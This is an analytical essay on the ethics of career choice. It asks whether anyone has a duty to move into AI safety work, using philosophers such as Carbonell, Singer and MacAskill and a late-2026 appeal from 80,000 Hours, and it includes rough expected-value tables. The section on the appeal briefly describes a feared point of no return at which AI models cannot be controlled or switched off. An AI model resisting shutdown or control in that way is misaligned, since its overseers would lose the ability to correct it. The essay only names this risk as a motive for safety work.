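# Whether morality can require changing careers to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe

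## The question and the moral terms it needs

The ethics of career choice is the part of practical ethics that covers what work people may do and how far other people's needs should guide the choice. One recent question is whether morality can require people to change careers to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, or whether doing so is only admirable. An AI catastrophe, which some people who build or study AI fear, is an outcome of advanced AI that kills a large part of humanity or permanently removes human control over the future. AI safety work is paid work in research, policy, communication or operations that is meant to make such an outcome less likely. Many people who now do something else could move into it.

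Take a software engineer of forty-one with two children at school. She writes billing software for hospitals, and she likes the work and the people. A small non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour has interviewed her twice, and she has perhaps one chance in three of an offer. The pay would be a third lower and the family would have to move. She thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is real, though she couldn't put a number on it. Three claims about her are easy to confuse:

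- It would be good if she switched.
- She has strong reason to switch.
- She would do wrong by staying.

The claim about wrongdoing is by far the strongest. According to Carbonell (2013), in *What We Know and What We Owe*, saying that someone has a moral obligation means that she has decisive reason to act, that others can legitimately demand it of her and hold her to account, and that feelings such as blame would be fitting if she failed. If the engineer turned the offer down, her interviewers might be sorry, but it is a further question whether they would have grounds to resent her.

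Career advice often stops short of claiming that anyone has a duty to follow it. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) ranks careers by how much altruistic reason a person has to choose them. He explicitly sets aside what she must do and what she has most reason to do, all things considered. Even if such a ranking were correct and put AI safety first, the engineer would be free to stay in her job unless a further argument showed that she had a duty to choose the top-ranked career.

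### Beneficence and what lies beyond duty

Beneficence is a moral duty to help others, including strangers, that does not arise from promises, family ties or past wrongs. Philosophers also use the word more loosely for helpful acts in general. *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, places these acts on a continuum. It starts with weak obligations, such as helping a stranger with a mild disability through a very heavy door, and moves to strong ones, such as rescuing someone when the danger to the rescuer is not severe. Ideals that nobody has to live up to are further along, and the acts of saints and heroes are at the far end. Philosophers have long disagreed about where on the continuum duty ends.

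A few philosophers think there is no general duty of this kind. Bernard Gert held that ordinary morality forbids causing harm but only encourages helping, except where helping is part of someone's role, as it is for a doctor. If he was right, beneficence cannot oblige the engineer to do anything. On a related minimal view, people owe help only to those with whom they have some special relation. Murphy (2020) points out in *Help and beneficence* that this view has difficulty with emergencies, since someone who could save a stranger's life with little sacrifice surely ought to. But Murphy adds that once people owe help to strangers, it is very hard to say how much they must sacrifice.

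According to one influential formula for the easy cases, a person has a duty to help when someone else risks a serious loss to a basic interest, her action (alone or with others') is necessary to prevent the loss and likely to succeed, helping brings her no significant risk, cost or burden, and the benefit outweighs any burden that remains. If the risk is real, the engineer's case meets the condition about stakes. It is doubtful that one more tester is necessary or likely to prevent anything, and the condition about burden plainly isn't met. She may still have a duty to help, because the formula's conditions are sufficient for a duty but may not be necessary.

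An act is supererogatory when it is good to do and goes beyond what duty requires. The modern secular debate began in 1958, when the philosopher J. O. Urmson objected that the usual sorting of acts into obligatory, permitted and forbidden had no place for a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. *Supererogation* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considers several definitions, among them "good to do but not wrong not to do". On that definition, declining a supererogatory act can be regrettable and have bad results without being wrong. If switching careers is supererogatory, the engineer might leave the world slightly less safe by staying, but nobody could blame her for it.

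### Requiring and permitting reasons

She could have a strong moral reason to switch and yet do nothing wrong by staying. Pummer (2025) explains how in *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy*, using a distinction from Joshua Gert. A requiring reason makes an act a duty unless something outweighs or blocks it. A permitting reason makes it permissible not to do what the requiring reasons favour, without creating a duty of its own.

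Suppose a boulder is about to crush a stranger, and you can stop it by pressing a button, at no loss to yourself. You have to press it. Now suppose you can save him only by losing both your arms. The requiring reason is just as strong, since the same life is at stake. But the loss of your arms is a permitting reason, and it seems strong enough to let you refuse, though you may still save him.

The engineer's family matters in both ways. She owes her children a home and a reasonable income, which gives her a requiring reason against any move that would endanger them. If the non-profit were about to run out of money, that reason might even make switching wrong. Her own wish to keep a job she enjoys, by contrast, at most permits her to stay.

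The distinction also shows that "I have no duty to switch" can mean two things. She may mean that she has no requiring reason in the first place, perhaps because her work would make no difference. Or she may mean that she has one, and that the cost to her blocks it. Suppose the non-profit now offers to match her salary and let her work from home. If her case rested on those costs, most of it has gone. If it rested on her making no difference, the better offer changes nothing. (Cost may not be the only source of permitting reasons, as the case of a musician who could have been a doctor suggests.)

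### An act that costs too much and a theory that asks too much

Carbonell distinguishes two conclusions that the size of a sacrifice can support. One is that a particular act requires too great a sacrifice from a particular person to be her duty. The other is that a whole moral theory is implausible because it is too demanding. The demandingness objection is that a moral principle is mistaken because it requires people to give up too much.

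The demandingness objection usually targets the form of consequentialism in which an act is right or wrong only because of its consequences. Tanyi's *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory* presents it in two steps. First, consequentialism requires people to keep promoting the good until further effort would burden them as much as it would benefit others. In a world with this much poverty, that means giving up most of what they have. Second, an adequate morality cannot require that much, so consequentialism is not an adequate morality.

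Two stories usually accompany the argument. In one, you have an envelope on your desk addressed to a famine charity, and the theory requires you to put all your money in it. In the other, you repeatedly choose between spending a pound on chocolate and giving it to a charity that saves children from a crippling illness. Each choice is trivial, but if you choose the charity every time, you end up very poor. The engineer's decision is closer to the envelope because she faces most of the demand at once, on the day she has to answer the offer, whereas in the chocolate story you can give for a while and then decide that you have done enough.

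Refuting consequentialism would not settle whether she must change careers, since a milder theory might still require her to switch when so much is at stake. Someone could also accept a very demanding morality and still think that this move is too much for this family. *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* defends the thesis that demandingness, even if it is a symptom of something wrong with consequentialism, cannot be the fundamental problem. If that is correct, she cannot defend staying in her job only by pointing to the size of her sacrifice. She also needs to explain why a loss to her should count for so much against a danger to everyone else.

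### Careers, jobs and fields of study

"Changing career" can mean several things. In *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, Cholbi (2020) defines a career as the sort of work a person does for economic reasons, and a job as the specific arrangement by which she earns her income. A person can therefore change jobs without changing careers. In Cholbi's example, Lionel Messi's career was professional football, and his job, when Cholbi wrote, was playing for Barcelona.

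A software engineer who went on writing software, but for a different employer and purpose, would change jobs without changing careers. A lawyer who retrained as a machine learning researcher would change careers. A student who moved from chemistry to AI policy would change her field of study, and may not yet have a career or job to lose. A researcher who left an AI company for a government testing institute might change only her employer.

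These differences matter because Cholbi holds careers and jobs to different standards. He thinks some careers are wrong in themselves, such as being a professional assassin, but otherwise leaves people largely free to choose their career because it shapes who they become. He gives them less freedom in choosing jobs within a career, where they should choose work that lets them do their fair share of improving the world. So the engineer can appeal to her identity less readily than the lawyer can. How much less depends on how narrowly one defines a career. If AI safety engineering is a separate career, she is changing careers, not just jobs.

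### Life Path Freedom

Most people would probably tell the engineer that the choice is up to her, and some philosophers would agree. When a reader of the website AskPhilosophers asked whether someone owed it to the world to follow an unwanted path and do great things for humanity, Baker (2005) replied that there is no general obligation to pursue something one doesn't expect to find satisfying.

Carbonell calls this idea Life Path Freedom, the principle that people are "not morally required to pursue the morally best career or life path" open to them. Life paths include long unpaid undertakings, such as having children or emigrating. She thinks the principle is probably true but gives no formal argument for it. She says those who should accept it include anyone who thinks an act can fail to be a duty because it requires a great sacrifice, and anyone who denies that the morally best option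 is always required. Strict maximising consequentialists would reject it, and so might people who believe that someone with Michelangelo's gifts has a duty to use them.

Carbonell makes Life Path Freedom a deliberately weak principle. It allows that a person can have very good reason to take the best path, and that others can criticise her for not taking it. It even allows for a duty to choose some minimally decent path. It does not specify how high that minimum is, and someone who takes AI catastrophe seriously may set it fairly high.

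It is weaker still in the engineer's case. Testing AI models is unlikely to be the morally best thing she could do with her life, but she has to answer the claim that it would be much better than working on billing software, and that she must therefore switch. Life Path Freedom doesn't answer that claim. To resist it, she needs a stronger principle, that people need not move even from a minimally helpful career to a more helpful one. Carbonell reports that the philosopher Sarah Buss takes this stronger principle to be widely accepted, and that Buss makes a convincing case that nobody has adequately defended it. Lange (2016), in *Should You Switch to an Altruistic Career*, agrees that the existing arguments fail, and calls the position an impasse before trying to find a way out.

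### Why a career is harder than a donation

Much of the philosophical argument about helping strangers concerns money, which is easy to divide. Peter Singer, who has long defended a very demanding duty to relieve poverty, has suggested that it may be wiser to ask the public for a share of income, such as 10 percent. The engineer has no obvious equivalent to this compromise between giving everything and giving nothing. She could volunteer in the evenings, but she can't take a tenth of the post at the non-profit.

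A career is also a long commitment, which MacAskill puts at over 80,000 hours. He notes that a donor who changes her mind about which cause matters most can send her money elsewhere, while a person who has spent years in one line of work may find it hard to move to another. This matters less for a software engineer, whose skills are useful in many jobs and who could probably find ordinary work again if AI safety turned out to be a mistake, than for someone who would have to retrain for five years first.

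Cholbi also appeals to identity, quoting the philosopher Norman Care: "one may be, in important part, one's career." He compares choosing a career with choosing a spouse. He imagines Truman, who likes Stella but doesn't love her enough for the marriage to be good for him. Stella adores him, and her family and friends all hope for a wedding. Truman has no duty to marry her, even if doing so would do the most good overall. The comparison is partly persuasive, but marrying without love defeats much of the purpose of marriage, whereas plenty of people do useful work they don't love. Cholbi grants that many people don't identify with their work, though he thinks this unfortunate.

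Lange adds that such attachment grows with time. He compares a career to a fountain pen that someone has used for fifteen years and would not trade for a better one. If he is right, a professor who has worked for decades has more to lose than an undergraduate, and the case for a duty to change should be strongest for students. Lange draws only the moderate conclusion that people may keep their careers but can still change them gradually.

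Finally, a donor can do her duty alone, with a bank transfer, but the engineer can't take a job unless an employer offers it to her. Cholbi points out that competition will keep many people out of the jobs that do most for the world. Until the engineer has an offer, morality could require at most that she try to get one. Having to move house and lose a third of her pay might excuse her from taking the job, but would hardly excuse her from filling in an application. So there could be a duty to apply, or at least to look into the work properly, even if there is no duty to accept.

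### A small literature

Philosophers have written little about this. One of the earliest discussions is Karl Marx's *Reflections of a young man on the choice of a profession*, which he wrote in August 1835 for his final school examinations, according to the Gifford Lectures. His advice to choose the career "which offers us the widest scope to work for mankind" is quoted in *Career choice*, a page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). Marx thought such a career would also make the person choosing it happiest. If that were reliably true, it would remove most of the engineer's difficulty.

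MacAskill remarked in 2013 that very little philosophical work existed on the ethics of career choice, and that most of it asked whether people may choose a non-altruistic career. Du Buisson (2022) made the same complaint in a prize essay. The question of duty is unsettled even among effective altruists. An editor of the EA Forum's wiki thought it unclear how far the community believes that people must take the most impactful career they can. Many of the arguments that bear on the engineer's decision therefore come from older disputes about famine relief and personal integrity.

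## A career adviser asks its audience to spend 2027 on AI safety

80,000 Hours is a non-profit that advises people on how to do good through their work. On 30 November 2026 Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts its podcast, published an appeal called *It's still up to us in 2027*. 80,000 Hours (2026) subtitled it "Spend 2027 working on AI safety" in its newsletter.

Rodriguez addresses people who think superintelligence (AI that outdoes humans at practically every mental task) might be only a year or two away and are scared of it. She says quite a few of them have the same plans for next year as they had five years ago. She asks those who think they could work on AI safety to make a plan that week and aim to apply for several jobs before Christmas. She includes listeners who already do important work, such as saving children's lives, and has separate advice for staff of AI companies. The engineer who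 writes billing software for hospitals could easily be in her audience, since she thinks the risk is real, has useful skills and hasn't changed careers.

### The argument of the appeal

Rodriguez relies on four claims, though she doesn't number them:

1. AI companies may pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months.
2. People can still make a catastrophe less likely before then.
3. The organisations that do this work can't find enough suitable staff.
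4. Many of her listeners could do it.

She uses "a point of no return" to mean that the companies could have models that are smarter than people in every way, don't do what people want, and can't be controlled or switched off. She thinks the companies are close to handing the development of AI over to their own models, with only a few people involved. She supports the second claim with some recent successes. California now requires the biggest AI companies to report publicly on how they manage risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Anthropic and OpenAI have started letting independent evaluators test their models, and several proposals to slow the most advanced AI are before Congress.

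If all four claims are true, it would be good for many listeners to move into AI safety. That is the weakest of the three claims one can make about the engineer. To show that the engineer would do wrong by staying, Rodriguez would also need a moral premise, such as that anyone who can help prevent a disaster of this size must do so even at considerable personal sacrifice. She neither states nor defends one. The closest she comes is "we need literally everybody who can help to help". But a need doesn't create a duty by itself. Even when a hospital is badly short of blood, not every healthy person who walks past without donating does wrong.

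### Advice, exhortation or a claim of duty

Career advice normally starts from what the client wants, and Rodriguez used to advise people that way. When they asked whether they should move to AI safety, she would answer "Yeah, maybe", because she was unsure how hard to push. She now says she won't hedge.

Rodriguez seems to stop short of asserting a duty in Carbonell's sense. She comes near to claiming that her listeners have decisive reason to act when she writes that many of them can and should, "because our lives depend on it". But she repeatedly asks them to act rather than demanding it, and someone who asks normally leaves the other person free to refuse. She also says that it is painful for her to ask people to leave other important work. She doesn't blame anyone either. She finds the reasons for staying put understandable, and she says she gets why many people drop out once they see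 how much work a move takes.

She is harder on herself. She would like to spend the next year in a normal job with normal hours, thinking about a second child, but she won't, because she doesn't think she could live with herself. Many people hold themselves to standards they would never impose on others, and Urmson's soldier who throws himself on a grenade might have said something similar. So her remark is only weak evidence that she thinks everyone else has a duty.

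The appeal is best read as an exhortation, backed by a claim that the reasons are very strong. Rodriguez explicitly asks for less than the subtitle suggests. She wants readers to make a plan and send some applications, which is the part of a career change that is easiest to defend as a duty.

### From a ranking to an appeal

80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, according to its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, and in 2025 it decided to put its active effort there. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can.) It would keep its older material online but do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI and list fewer jobs in other fields. The main reasons it gave were that AGI might come soon, few people worked on the risks, and laws and norms were not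 yet fixed.

They wrote that even some people trying to maximise the good they do should work on something other than AI safety. When an EA Forum reader objected that the world would still need people to reduce suffering in whatever time was left, an 80,000 Hours staff member agreed and said it was incredibly valuable for that work to continue.

80,000 Hours' *The case for prioritising AI risks*, also from 2025, encouraged almost everyone interested in a high-impact career to consider AI seriously. It made exceptions for people who can't make a large change now, have a far better fit with a job on another problem, are less convinced by the arguments, or are too unsure how to help. The engineer could claim the first exception, at least until her children finish school.

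On 27 October, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) asked her audience to understand the options for slowing AI, arguing that what voters understand and ask for will shape the rules. Five weeks later she asked the same audience to change jobs. The moral view behind the two requests may well be the same, but her estimate of how much time is left had changed.

### How much time there is

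Other people who follow AI closely reached similar estimates that month. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. He relied heavily on a report by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, about how far the AI company Anthropic had automated its own research. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave a series of public lectures in November. He expects AI to improve much faster in 2027 and 2028 as it takes over AI research, according to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026).

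Some forecasts are slower, including one from 80,000 Hours itself. Until January 2026 its strategy page described AGI "by 2030" as plausible. Its staff then changed the wording to "within the next decade", and explained in a footnote that they now thought AGI more likely to come between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. They gave neither period a probability above 50%. Less than a year later, one of their colleagues told listeners that 2027 could be the last year in which they might make a difference.

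New evidence can justify a change of that size, and much of Jurkovic's evidence is from November. But his median of early 2028 leaves a 50% chance of a later date, and it assumes no slowdown. Rodriguez says only that the point of no return *could* come that soon. This makes her first claim much easier to defend, since a modest chance of a very short timeline can be enough reason to hurry. It also means that the engineer must plan for the more ordinary case, in which the point of no return hasn't come by 2028 and she still has a mortgage to pay.

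The risk of a catastrophe also depends on more than the date of superintelligence. For Rodriguez's point of no return to arrive in 18 months, someone has to build superintelligent models by then, the models have to have the wrong goals, and people have to fail to contain them. Someone might put the first at 40 percent and the other two together at 20 percent, which would make the risk 8 percent. Another person could accept the same date but think that the companies will probably keep control.

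Published estimates of the risk differ by more than a factor of twenty. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at about one in ten. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) gave 0.38 percent. These estimates predate today's systems and cover many decades, so nobody can read a figure for 2027 directly from them, and Rodriguez doesn't offer one.

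### Why a short timeline cuts both ways

Rodriguez takes an argument for acting quickly from Claire Zabel, who leads a team at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving that looks for projects that would help if transformative AI comes soon. (Rodriguez discloses that Coefficient Giving is one of the largest funders of 80,000 Hours.) If there is one year left, and it takes three months to learn the field, find a role and get up to speed, nine useful months remain. Someone who waits a month before starting has only eight, and loses about 11 percent of the good she could have done.

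If ten years were left instead, three months of preparation would leave 117 useful months, and a month's delay would lose less than 1 percent of them. Hesitating is therefore worse when the timeline is shorter.

But a short timeline also rules out long preparation, because a person who needs two years of study before she can contribute will contribute nothing if there is only one year left. Suppose a lawyer can either start an AI policy job within three months or spend two years retraining as a machine learning researcher and then be twice as useful. Suppose also that there is either one year left or ten, and that the field could do the same total amount of good in both cases. The table shows what share of one full-time worker's contribution she would make.

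| | One year left | Ten years left |
|---|---|---|
| Policy job after three months | 0.75 | 0.975 |
| Two years of retraining, then double the value | 0 | 1.6 |

Retraining is the better choice if she thinks the one-year case is less than about 45 percent likely. Someone who shares Rodriguez's fear but thinks ten years more likely than one might therefore do best to ignore the Christmas deadline and go back to university. These figures are invented, but anyone who would have to learn a new trade first faces the same conflict.

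It matters less for people who can use the skills they have. In 2025 staff at 80,000 Hours thought that about 100 hours of reading and conversations was often enough preparation to find a job, which takes about three months at eight hours a week. In a later newsletter, 80,000 Hours recommends looking for "the 'AI safety version' of your current job". Journalists can explain the risks to the public, and event planners can run an organisation's operations. In his first AI-related job, one manager worked with a former critical care nurse. 80,000 Hours adds in the same newsletter that starting from scratch may be best for some people, especially those under thirty. That is good advice if the timeline is ten years, but not if it is one.

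A short timeline also makes the request smaller. Rodriguez tells people who leave other work that they can return to it if humanity gets through this period, so she is asking for a year or two of a working life. The engineer could probably go back to billing software in 2029. But an academic who leaves may find that nobody will hire her again, and a mother whose children have changed schools twice can't undo the harm to them.

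### Which work would help in time

Zabel recommends three kinds of work: influencing AI companies, influencing policy that can move very fast, and doing safety research that can produce benefits quickly. Rodriguez's examples include testing how risky models are, so the engineer's possible job would qualify.

Jurkovic thinks most of the non-technical people in AI safety are not pursuing plans that are likely to pay off in the next 6 to 12 months. He would have them press the AI companies for a pause or a sharp slowdown, lobby the state government of California for one, or, if a much worse incident than those so far occurs, lobby the federal government. If he is right, the second claim in Rodriguez's argument needs narrowing, because a person would have to join the part of the field that can achieve something before the deadline, rather than just any part. She would often be relying on a political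 judgement about which part that is.

### What one more worker adds

A rough calculation helps to show how much turns on each assumption. Multiply the following:

- the risk of an AI catastrophe
- the share of that risk which the whole field could remove
- one divided by the number of people in the field
- this person's chance of getting a job
- the share of her work that nobody else would have done

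If the risk is 10 percent, the share of it that can be removed is 10 percent, there are 10,000 workers, the chance of getting a job is 0.3, and the share of the work that nobody else would have done is 0.3, the result is 9 in 100 million. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, that is 720 expected lives. If the risk and the removable share are each 1 percent instead, it is about 7.

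Both results are illustrations rather than estimates, because nobody has measured what share of the risk the field could remove. A share of zero is quite possible if the work comes too late or the companies ignore it. The next table starts from the 720 lives and changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Expected lives |
|---|---|
| None | 720 |
| Risk and removable share both 1 percent | 7 |
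| 3,000 workers | 2,400 |
| 1,100 workers | 6,500 |
| Chance of a job 0.05 | 120 |
| Share nobody else would have done 0.1 | 240 |
| Three months of a single year lost to the move | 540 |
| An extra worker adds half as much as the average one | 360 |

The number of people working on AI safety depends on whom one counts. 80,000 Hours put it at under 10,000 in 2025, while its *This is your most important decision* gives "a few thousand" at most. Organisations that specialise in AI safety employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time people that year, but this leaves out many academics and others who do similar work under a different name. The smaller figures make one more person look more valuable only if a small field could remove as much of the risk as a large one. That is doubtful, so an estimate that assumes fewer workers should probably also assume that they can remove less of the risk.

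Dividing by the number of workers also gives the average contribution, but the engineer would be one more worker in the field. The best projects usually get staff first, so an extra worker may add less than the average. If the field's total effect grew with the square root of its size, she would add half the average, as in the last row. She might add more than the average if she filled a gap that was holding up everyone else.

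A count of expected lives leaves out people who have not been born yet, and it would also leave out an AI catastrophe in which humans permanently lost control without dying. It also obscures how unlikely her decision is to affect whether a catastrophe happens. A chance of 9 in 100 million is about 1 in 11 million, so she will almost certainly make no difference. Someone might reasonably doubt that such a tiny chance can create a duty, however many lives are at stake. A defender of the duty can reply that if 10,000 people each ignored their tiny chance, they would together give up a reduction of one percentage point in the risk of everyone's death.

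Some AI safety work could also do harm, for example by helping to build up an AI company that later makes the danger worse. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* suggests that Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI may have done this.

### Whether someone else would do the job

The last item in the calculation is replaceability, or how much of the same work someone else would have done. MacAskill gives the example of Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity in a poor country. Charity jobs are competitive, and if Sophie turned hers down, the charity would hire the next candidate, who is slightly less good and would save nine. So taking the job would save one additional life a week.

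In the calculation's terms, a tenth of Sophie's work is work that nobody else would have done. If the engineer were as replaceable as Sophie, the 720 lives would fall to 240. The example considers only the first replacement, but MacAskill notes that real cases can be more complicated. The person who loses the job to Sophie goes somewhere else. If he takes another post at a good charity, Sophie's choice has added nearly a whole doctor to the charities combined. If the tester who loses the job to the engineer leaves to sell advertising, the engineer's choice has added very little.

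A shortage of staff would make her harder to replace. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), 金融界's Chinese account of a Business Insider report, quotes Beth Barnes, the head of METR, which she founded after leaving OpenAI. Barnes says that METR can raise the money it needs, but that the supply of people limits its growth. METR had 35 staff in August 2026 and wanted to be many times larger, but it was struggling to hire at salaries of up to $503,000.

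InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports, from LinkedIn data, that vacancies related to AI safety rose by 91 percent in twelve months. That count includes jobs for analysts who enforce rules on child protection and similar matters, so it is a poor guide to how many people work against an AI catastrophe. A rise in vacancies also doesn't show how many applicants each one attracts.

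Jobs can stay empty even when most applicants are rejected. If an employer has a very high standard and leaves a post vacant when nobody meets it, the few people who do meet it are almost irreplaceable, and everyone else has hardly any chance of an offer. For a typical applicant to such an employer, the chance of a job might be 0.05, and the share of her work that nobody else would have done might be 0.9. Their product is 0.045, half of what the two figures of 0.3 give, so the total drops to 360 lives. A shortage of this kind therefore doesn't necessarily make it more valuable for an ordinary listener to apply. Rodriguez partly acknowledges this when she says that organisations can't find "the right people".

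The adviser's success stories don't show what an ordinary applicant's chances are. One colleague built a website that matched people with AI safety jobs, and this led to his job at 80,000 Hours. The organisation says on its newsletter page that it has supported more than 1,000 people in shifting their careers to AI risk, but we would need to know how many tried to work out a success rate. The engineer can judge her chances better from how her own interviews went, and her one chance in three is close to the 0.3 in the calculation.

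### Comparing the job with a donation

The engineer must decide first whether to pursue the job and then, if she gets an offer, whether to accept it. Her chance of an offer matters only to the first decision. Applying risks only some time and pride, and the expected benefit is 720 lives on the higher assumptions or 7 on the lower. Once she has an offer, the benefit of accepting rises to 2,400 lives or 24, but accepting also means lower pay and a move. People make the job look worse than it is when they reduce the benefit to reflect her chance of an offer but count the lower pay and the move in full.

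She could donate to charity instead. According to 80,000 Hours' essay on career choice, giving $7,000 a year to a well-chosen charity can save about two people a year from malaria, which is about $3,500 per life. At that price, saving 720 lives would cost about $2.5 million, and saving 7 would cost about $25,000.

Suppose she earns $150,000, so that the new job would cost her $50,000 a year. If she could afford that loss, she could also afford to stay and donate the money, which would save about 14 lives a year. On the higher assumptions, the job would do far more good than the donations. On the lower ones, the job would save 24 lives, which is more than one year of donations would save but fewer than two years would. The inputs are too rough for this comparison to favor either option. Anyone who accepts the lower assumptions and still thinks she must switch has to explain why it would be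 wrong for her to stay and donate, which would spare her family the move and let her keep work she likes.

MacAskill's 2013 comparison strongly favored donating over working for a charity. He guessed that a typical graduate in a well-paid and morally unobjectionable career could fund two charity workers, at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined. He also assumed that half of the good from her charity job would have happened without her. Together, these figures give donating a fortyfold advantage (2 × 10 × 2). The argument holds only if money is what the charity lacks. If Barnes is right about METR, it can't easily use a donation to hire another tester, and a commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* expects much more funding to arrive soon, partly from donors connected with Anthropic. Donating to AI safety may then be a poor substitute for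 working in it, though donating to a malaria charity still saves lives.

### Personal fit, rejection and guilt

So far the calculation has treated the engineer as an average worker. 80,000 Hours describes a career's impact as the product of how pressing the problem is, how much the path lets a person contribute, and how well she fits it. Someone who doubled all three would have eight times the impact. Because the factors are multiplied, a person who is hopeless at the work achieves almost nothing on even the most important problem, and she may take up the time of colleagues who are good at it.

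Poor fit weakens the case for a duty in two ways. She would achieve less, so the requiring reason is weaker. People are also usually unhappy in jobs they do badly, so the move would be a greater sacrifice for her, which strengthens her permitting reason to refuse. Two people with the same beliefs about AI, the same salary and the same family circumstances could therefore have different duties if one is better suited to the work.

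Often a person can only find out whether she fits by trying, and trying can be hard. Rodriguez says that some of her lowest moments in her twenties came while she was applying for jobs in effective altruism. She warns that applicants may hear nothing back and take the silence as a verdict on themselves. Even a good candidate may well get no offers. If she has a one in ten chance at each of five organisations, and their decisions are independent, she has a 41 percent chance of at least one offer. The decisions usually aren't independent, because employers look for the same things, so her real chance is lower. Rodriguez tells people to try anyway, and says that those who fail will at least know they gave it their best shot. That may comfort someone who has spent a few evenings on an application, but it would be less comfort to someone who gave up her job first.

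Some people in the field worry that those who join only because they feel they must, driven by guilt and fear with no interest in the work, will do it less well and be more likely to burn out. The worry seems strongest for research, where nobody can tell them exactly what to do and they need curiosity to keep going. It is weaker for accounting or event planning, which plenty of people do well without loving the work.

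If the worry is right, an appeal that works by making people feel guilty could fill the field with workers who add less than the calculation assumes. There could still be a duty, because a duty to do something is seldom a duty to do it out of guilt. A parent who has to get up at night for a baby can do it from love. But if only a sense of duty would get a particular person to move into the field, her employer and anyone estimating how much good she would do should expect less from her.

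The engineer can learn more before she decides. Her two interviews are some evidence that she would be good at testing models, and she could do a small project in the evenings to find out whether she likes it. The non-profit might also agree to a short remote contract, which would let her try the work before her family moves.

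## From saving a drowning child to choosing a career

Rodriguez's appeal needed a moral premise to turn good advice into a duty, and the best-known candidate comes from an essay about famine. Singer, in *Famine, Affluence and Morality*, was writing in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made at least nine million people in East Bengal destitute refugees. He imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He ought to wade in and pull the child out, since muddy clothes matter very little beside a death. He offers two principles that would explain why:

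- **Strong:** if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
- **Moderate:** if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it.

Singer thinks the strong principle is correct. He includes the moderate one to show that even a principle hardly anyone could deny would transform life in rich countries. Under both principles, it doesn't matter how far away the victim is or how many other people could help. He concludes that giving to famine relief isn't charity in the usual sense, and that someone who buys new clothes to look well dressed does something wrong if the money could have kept another person from starving.

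Many critics thought this followed only if one was already a consequentialist. Cullity (1994), in *International Aid and the Scope of Kindness*, agrees that Singer's own argument fails, but still concludes, on different grounds, that giving nothing at all is wrong. He argues that a kind person who can save a stranger's life treats the danger to him as reason enough to help, unless something excuses her. A large sacrifice might excuse her, but distance can't, because it doesn't reduce the stranger's need or increase the sacrifice needed to help him. Cullity grants that ignoring a child right in front of you shows a deeper indifference and may be worse, but thinks ignoring a distant one is wrong in the same way. So even if the engineer rejects consequentialism, she still has to explain why she isn't helping.

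### What the two principles require of a career

Singer writes mostly about money, but near the end of the essay he turns to work, and accepts much of what critics call too demanding. Given how much preventable misery there is, he says, we ought to be "working full time to relieve great suffering". He allows for exhaustion, since people who wear themselves out help less. Otherwise he thinks the conclusion counts against our ordinary standards, which he believes depend heavily on what the people around us do. If people consider a rich man very generous for giving away 5 percent of his income, a proposal to give half sounds absurd to them. Similarly, moving into AI safety probably seems less extreme to someone whose friends have already done it.

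On the strong principle, the engineer may keep her job only if leaving it would mean sacrificing something comparable to what she could prevent. Once she had a job offer, she could expect to save 2,400 lives on the higher of the earlier assumptions and 24 on the lower. Losing a third of her pay and moving her children to new schools is not comparable to 24 deaths. But Singer also counts failing to promote a comparable good as a sacrifice, so she may stay if she would donate enough to save 24 people, though not if she would spend the money on a bigger kitchen. The principle would therefore require her to devote her working life to whatever prevents the most suffering, which is AI safety only if nothing else she could do is better.

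The moderate principle's demands depend on what counts as morally significant, which Singer deliberately left his readers to decide. The philosopher John Arthur pointed out that someone could think even fashionable clothes significant without being obviously irrational. In a later postscript, Singer accepted the point and called the moderate principle too weak, because it makes the duty too easy to avoid. The duty is even easier to avoid with careers, because almost everyone thinks that a child's friendships and a parent's satisfying work are morally significant. The engineer therefore has an excuse. A graduate with similar offers from an advertising company and a group that tests AI models has no such excuse if she would be about as happy in either job.

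### Service before self-realisation

MacAskill names Norman Care, Peter Unger and Sarah Buss as modern philosophers who have argued against the view that people may choose a non-altruistic career.

Care published an article called "Career choice" in 1984. Kovac (2007), in *Moral Rules, Moral Ideals, and Use-Inspired Research*, gives an account of his position, which runs roughly as follows:

1. How much a need matters depends on what it is a need for. People need food, shelter and medical care in order to lead decent and productive lives, so others must meet those needs, whatever the cost.
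2. Much of the world's population lacks these things, the gap between rich and poor countries is enormous, and existing aid is plainly inadequate.
3. Some people are in a position both to fulfil themselves and to contribute to the lives of others. Care calls them "competent individuals".
4. In these circumstances, competent individuals must put their responsibility to others ahead of self-realisation when they make major decisions, including the choice of a career.

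Care calls this view shared-fate individualism. He finds support for it in Kant and in John Rawls's theory of justice, though Kovac admits that Care doesn't completely justify it. The view depends on the state of the world, so if everyone could pursue projects of their own, people could choose their careers much more freely.

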